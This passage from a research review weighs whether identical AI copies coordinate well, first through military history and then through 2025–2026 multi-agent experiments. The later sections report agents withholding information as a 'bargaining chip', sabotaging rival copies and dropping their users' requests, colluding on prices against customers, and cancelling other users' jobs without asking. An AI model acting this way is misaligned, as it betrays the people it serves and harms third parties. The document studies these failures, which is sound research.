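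The opposite problem is having too much to read. If each of Bostrom's billion copies recorded one 20-word sentence an hour, every hourly update would contain 20 billion words. The copies would have to search the record rather than read it, and a copy would search only if it suspected there was something to find. The F-15 pilots had no reason to look up the times of the helicopter flights because they did not expect them.

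Building the lessons into the model itself would avoid the reading, but would require sorting the lessons that hold everywhere from those that suit only one copy's job. Bostrom also notes that direct memory transfer needs standard formats, and that the earliest brain emulations would not be able to do it easily. Patel mentions that a narrow channel can be worth keeping even if a wide one is available, because an agent that has to fit what it knows into a limited set of symbols has to work out what matters.

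Shulman's method of keeping copies' aims alike makes shared experience harder to keep, because a copy that returns to its saved state forgets the job it has just done. If a copy needs 20 minutes to read up on a task and is replaced after an hour, it spends a third of its working time reading. The American army had a similar problem with its one-year tours in Vietnam. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned what it needs, so that later copies have less to read. But that version has had new experiences, so a cautious owner would test its loyalty again before copying it.

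### Which military failures copying would have prevented

Some failures in the military record happened because people were not alike enough, but others happened among people trained as uniformly as their army could manage.

| Case | What people shared or lacked | What copying would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Austrian regiments before 1749 | Each colonel had his own manual | Every regiment would have understood a command the same way |
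| American infantry replacements, 1944 | Courses of very different lengths | Every newcomer would have had the full training |
| Ukraine's 82nd Brigade, 2023 | Vehicles and manuals from three countries | Crews could have shared what they knew, but not spare parts |
| The Black Hawks, 1994 | A common order, with local exceptions | Little, if each copy had adapted to its own unit's work |
| The Marne, 1914 | The same staff education but different information | Little, unless the copies also had the same reports |
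| Vierzehnheiligen, 1806 | The same drill, which did not suit the enemy | Nothing, if the copies had learned the same drill |
| Fort Irwin, 1980s | Manuals that neglected reconnaissance | Nothing, if the copies had learned from the same manuals |

The first two cases support the claim, because armies spent decades trying to produce a degree of uniformity that copying would provide at once. In the last three cases, more uniformity would not have helped, because the officers either knew different things or had all learned a rule that did not fit the situation.

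The Black Hawk case is probably the closest to what might happen among copies. Copies that keep notes or learn on the job could develop different practices, as those units did. Resetting them would stop this but also erase any useful local shortcuts.

The table doesn't show how often either kind of failure occurs. Historians write far more about defeats than about ordinary days when a common procedure prevented an argument.

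Copying may also help because an army could choose its best commanders to copy, an advantage that has little to do with sameness. At Sedan in 1940, ten copies of Lafontaine might all have taken nine hours to order a counterattack, while ten copies of a quicker general might have stopped the Germans at the river. Patel expects firms to copy their most talented workers, and that would raise output even if the copies coordinated no better than strangers.

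### How copies differ from soldiers

Copies are far more alike than any drilled soldiers, because they share everything training put into the model. A defender of the claim can reasonably say that no army's soldiers were ever alike enough to test it.

AI copies also feel no fear under fire, although Shulman's emulations might, because they imitate people. Fear and exhaustion explain much of why soldiers perform worse in battle than in drill, so copies would probably keep up a trained routine better than soldiers have. They would also be easier to replace than Frederick II's soldiers, who were drilled for two years. Shulman writes that a superorganism could lose 90 per cent of its members in a war and treat this much like the everyday deletion and replacement of copies.

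A developer can also copy a whole team, including the working habits its members have formed together. Patel suggests doing this with small teams that have already succeeded. The US Army could build COHORT companies only by taking sergeants from other units, whereas copying a team leaves the original intact. A developer could also replace every copy with a new version almost at once, so changes, and any faults in them, could spread faster than a new doctrine spreads through an army.

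Other differences count against the claim. Men in the same battalion stood within sight of one another and mostly had the same job, but copies may work on unrelated tasks without seeing each other's work. Soldiers also brought knowledge that the army had not taught them, and some used it to make up for bad rules, as the F-16 squadron in Iraq did when it obtained the helicopters' schedule. Armies never managed to remove this variety in what soldiers knew, so they may have benefited from it without noticing. Copies would have less of it, so the military record may understate how badly copies could go wrong together.

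### Ten commanders with one judgement

Suppose ten commanders face the same kind of decision in a campaign, and each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it. If their errors are independent, five or more of them will misjudge it in roughly one campaign in 600. If they reason identically from identical information, all ten will misjudge it in one campaign in ten.

Both groups make one error on average, so an inspector who graded the commanders one at a time would see no difference between the groups. But if an army can survive four bad decisions and not five, disaster is about 60 times as likely when the commanders think alike.

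Thinking alike is safer when one mistake is enough to cause disaster. If each commander has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, at least one of ten independent commanders will do so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for ten identical ones. *The unilateralist's curse and the case for a principle of conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all of them want only the common good, somebody acts more often than is best when each follows his own judgement. Ten copies with the same information would in effect make a single judgement, so they would avoid the extra risk.

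Most real groups would fall between the two extremes. Suppose that in 30 per cent of campaigns the commanders all reason from the same reports and are right or wrong together, while in the rest they err independently. Five or more would then be wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, about 19 times as often as if their errors were always independent. An intelligent enemy could raise this rate further, because whatever deceives one copy is likely to deceive the others.

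Giving copies different contexts should make their errors less alike when the errors come from bad reports, but it does less about errors that come from the model itself. Different contexts also make it harder for each copy to predict the others, which was supposed to be one of the main advantages of identical copies. Clausewitz's remedy, separate drafts by officers with different biases, would help less with copies of one model, because they would probably share many biases.

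## Experiments with groups of identical AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 several research groups ran copies of one AI model together and measured how well the copies coordinated. Most of the experiments compare the copies with a single agent doing the whole job, or with a perfect score, so they measure how much trouble copies still have coordinating. Only a few compare copies with teams of different models, which is the best way to find out whether being identical helps.

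### Same-model and mixed teams

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. They built ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools, trade and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn. In others, one agent starts the work and another must finish it soon after. The game sets these requirements anew for each run, so a team cannot rely on a memorized pattern.

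Each agent specializes as a warrior, forager or miner. On the hardest setting, an agent that tries something outside its specialism succeeds one time in ten. The agents receive written rules, see only their own surroundings, and can broadcast messages and keep private notes. A team's score is the percentage of the available reward it collects, and tasks that need coordination also have a separate score.

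The researchers formed six mixed teams of three models each. They compared each team's score with the average score of its three models when each model played with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six did better on ordinary tasks, so their overall scores hardly differed.

This is evidence that sameness helps, but the comparison is biased towards teams of copies. Suppose a task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, and three models do so 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Teams of copies then succeed in 73, 22 and 3 per cent of attempts, or 32 per cent on average. A team with one of each model succeeds in only 16 per cent, even if its members understand one another perfectly, because the weakest member lowers the whole team's success rate.

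Weak partners cannot explain every result, though. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two smaller models from Google's Gemma family scored 5.0 on coordination, although even the weakest of the three scored 8.8 when teamed with copies of itself. Giving the same three models different roles raised the score to 8.6. That 3.6-point change was slightly larger than the average effect of mixing models.

Even teams of copies had trouble working together. The 13 same-model teams collected about 6 per cent of the reward on average, and the best of them, three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, collected 15 per cent on the hardest setting. Three of the researchers also played as a team, collecting 27 per cent in one session on the easiest setting and 22 per cent in one on the hardest, where they used only 455 of the 10,000 available turns. Two sessions are a very small sample, and the players had helped to design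 the game. On the hardest setting, the researchers' coordination score was 18.9, barely above the Gemini team's 17.5, so most of their lead came from ordinary tasks.

The copies also relied heavily on messages. Without them, the Gemini team's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3. If copies could predict one another well just by reasoning alike, the score should have fallen much less.

Mixing models had a different effect in *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, two agents each saw half of a puzzle and exchanged messages to solve it. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 out of 1, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A pair with one of each scored 0.73, above the midpoint of 0.61 between those two scores. The pairs that combined GPT-4.1 nano with other strong models also scored above the midpoint.

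The difference probably comes from the tasks. A strong agent can ask its partner for the missing half of a puzzle and do most of the reasoning itself, but in ALEM it cannot complete a task alone that needs three agents at once. Copies of a good model have the clearest advantage when every member of the group has to perform well.

### Agreeing on an arbitrary choice

Copies coordinate much more easily when they only have to agree and any option will do. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) formed each group from agents running on the same model and gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. The agents then took turns seeing a list of the others' choices and choosing again, without being told to agree.

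For nearly every model, the choices fitted the same formula:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent chooses option A, and m is A's lead as a share of the group. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 agents out of 100 favour A, m is 0.2. With a majority force of 1, the next agent then chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, so the majority barely persists. With a force of 3.75, the agent chooses A 82 per cent of the time, and the majority grows until it includes everyone. A group of 50 needs a force of about 2 to agree fully within a reasonable time, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

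For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still more than strong enough for agreement at 1,000, the largest group size tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that these limits come from perception, because agents misjudge the size of a majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as the lists grew, so the cause is still in dispute. If it is perception, giving each agent a tally instead of a list might remove the limits.

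The models in this experiment are old, and the task left out almost everything that makes coordination hard. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the experiment had found only "a basic ingredient" of coordination and did not prove that agents could handle complicated joint work. A group can also agree on the wrong thing. Research described by City St George's, a London university, found that groups settled on choices that did not match what their individual agents preferred, and that a group's behaviour could change with its size.

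Messages did not always help copies agree. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a game in which agents chose between red and blue. With most of the open models, the largest connected group of agents with the same colour was smaller when neighbours could exchange messages than when they could not.

### When every copy makes the same choice

Similarity becomes a problem when the copies should be doing different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another trial, the agents had to make something impressive, and more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that simulates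 light. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

A clash of names is easy to fix, but the same habit can cause a correlated error that overloads a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one in 20,500.

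Identical copies can make the same choice even when they are trying to differ. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a small experiment published on an independent website in November 2026, asked forty copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100. All forty said 37. The experimenters then told copies to pick a number that few of the others would choose. Most looked for something random in their surroundings and derived a number from a session identifier, but they all had the same identifier, and 18 of the forty chose 60. When each copy had a private token, their choices spread out about as well as dice rolls.

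The private token distinguished each copy from the others, as a number distinguished each Prussian platoon. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its trials, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on the same model.

### Facts divided among copies

Copies with different contexts are less likely to clash, but one copy may then know something another needs. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although one agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

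Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. Their discussions kept returning to what the members already had in common. Human groups often do this too, and using identical copies does not prevent it.

Sun and colleagues tested how dividing information affects performance, using 32 puzzles and 11 models. They compared two copies, each with half the information, with one copy that had all of it. The weakest models' scores fell by about half when they worked in pairs. Stronger models' scores fell less, but even the best models did worse in pairs. Scores fell most on spatial puzzles, because one wrong step can spoil the rest of a path.

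The models could solve these puzzles alone, so pairs failed mainly because the agents communicated poorly. In failed pairs, an agent often stated a fact that neither half of the puzzle contained, or did not ask its partner for the missing information. Many pairs never combined the two halves, or accepted an answer without working it out again.

Some agents did not pass on information that their partners needed. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of one model play a game of twenty rounds. Each agent had tasks that needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agents held each piece, and agents lost nothing by sharing. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that always requested information, sent it and submitted tasks immediately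 completed 204 tasks. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that and copies of OpenAI's o3-mini 50 per cent, but copies of the more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent.

To find the cause, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, the o3 agents reached 95 per cent, so they knew how to ask for information and use it. When a program made every request and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15 per cent. In its private reasoning, one o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

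The ten copies of o3 had the same training and explicit goal, yet they bargained like rivals, which is a serious problem for the argument that copies with a common goal will cooperate. But only particular models had this fault. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 per cent, and copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91 per cent, when they only had to answer requests. All eight models in the study date from 2025.

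### Copies on a large project

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide up, and a group of copies did well at it. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. The group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Agents that worked independently, each on its own part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents.

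Much of the difference came from where the agents looked. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside them. Within the core directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the methods complement each other. The agents in the group also built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw, so part of their success may have come from becoming less alike.

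Writing a large program is harder, because agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 copies 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code by opening pull requests for others to merge. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but the groups merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

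Newer models avoided most of these conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but did so by working mostly in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. The games were bad whichever model built them, so a high merge rate is weak evidence of good teamwork.

Groups have had better results in research. Anthropic had Claude copies research methods for training other models, then tested their best method on tasks they had not seen. On a scale where 1.0 matches a model trained on correct answers, the method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. This is a success, but it does not show how much the copies gained from working together.

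Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team in which agents with different roles worked towards a common goal. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical.

### Copies that serve different people

Copies can also receive conflicting instructions. For each model it tested, Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Over four hours, copies of every model came to treat the others as opponents and interfered with their work.

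Outcomes differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy forcing the others out, or never reached a settlement. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the copies worked out that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. Some truces came only after one copy had won by force and then backed down. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing copies gave up what their users had asked for.

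Copies with separate interests can also cooperate in ways that harm others. In another trial, Anthropic told three to eight agents to sell goods and maximize their own profits. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched prices to the penny through the public listings when they didn't. There was little friction between the sellers, but their customers would have paid higher prices.

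Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied less extreme conflicts with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each agent served a different user, but all of them drew on one resource. The researchers report results separately for each model, so the agents in a team were evidently copies. A coordinator, a single agent that handled everyone's requests, generally did better than the team in all four settings.

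In one setting, 4 to 16 users shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator and 7 per cent for teams that could not. The share of agents that took any action fell as teams grew. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team.

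Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so avoiding conflict did not ensure that a team used its budget well.

In another setting, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 85 per cent. In 80 per cent of the cases that the teams missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end but nobody made the booking in time, so missing information was seldom the main reason. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them, by 81 per cent to 70. They could still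 read shared patient notes, which were apparently enough.

Messages could also arrive too late. In group food orders and travel bookings, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order or booking had almost always been sent this request, but had it in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases when it made the final choice for the group. This happened because the system delivered new messages only when an agent finished its current turn. Armies have a similar problem when an order reaches a regiment that has already marched.

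### What reduced the failures

Newer models did better in most of these tests, but general ability does not explain all of the improvement. More capable models could agree on an arbitrary choice in larger groups, and pairs of them lost less performance when they divided a puzzle. However, o3 shared less than the weaker o3-mini, and Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models often locked other agents out before they made peace. The comparisons do not separate the effect of cooperation training from the effects of other changes between models.

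Simply training agents to trust one another more could cause new failures. When only one agent in a group knows a fact the group needs, the others have to listen to it even if it is alone in disagreeing with them, but an agent that believes every report is easy to deceive. Anthropic tested the risk of deception by having a single agent rely on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Newer models were better at noticing when the reports contradicted each other.

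Researchers also tried to improve coordination without changing the models, by means of roles, rules and small changes to the system.

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy game | Fixed roles, or one agent as chief executive | Little difference |
| Ten copies of o3 sharing information | A written rule to ask, send and submit at once | From 17% to about 31% of the best result |
| Ten copies of o3 sharing information | A small payment for each piece shared | From 17% to about 49% |
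| Puzzles split between two copies | Four instructions on stating, requesting, combining and checking facts | Recovered about 38% of the loss |
| Shared computing budget, Claude models | A leader told to rank jobs by value | Beat the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | Three standing instructions on booking urgent patients | From 71% to 95%; the coordinator reached 84% |
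| Group orders, Opus 5 | Only a leader could place the order | Rescued 47% of failed runs; an unchanged rerun rescued 46% |
| Group orders, Opus 5 | No order until the agent had read its messages | Rescued 73% of failed runs |

Having a leader helped when nobody was setting priorities for the budget, but it made almost no difference to group orders, where the problem was unread messages. In a fourth setting, four agents had to get corrections into shared software before a deadline. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one once they all knew the order of priority. Paliskara and colleagues therefore had to identify each problem before choosing a remedy, much as armies wrote new procedures after something had failed.

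The successful instructions were also narrow. The researchers wrote them after seeing how the agents failed and tested them on the same kinds of scenario, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The clinic's agents did best when ordered never to offer an urgent patient anything but a same-day appointment. If a patient needed an ambulance instead, every copy that followed this rule literally would make the same mistake.
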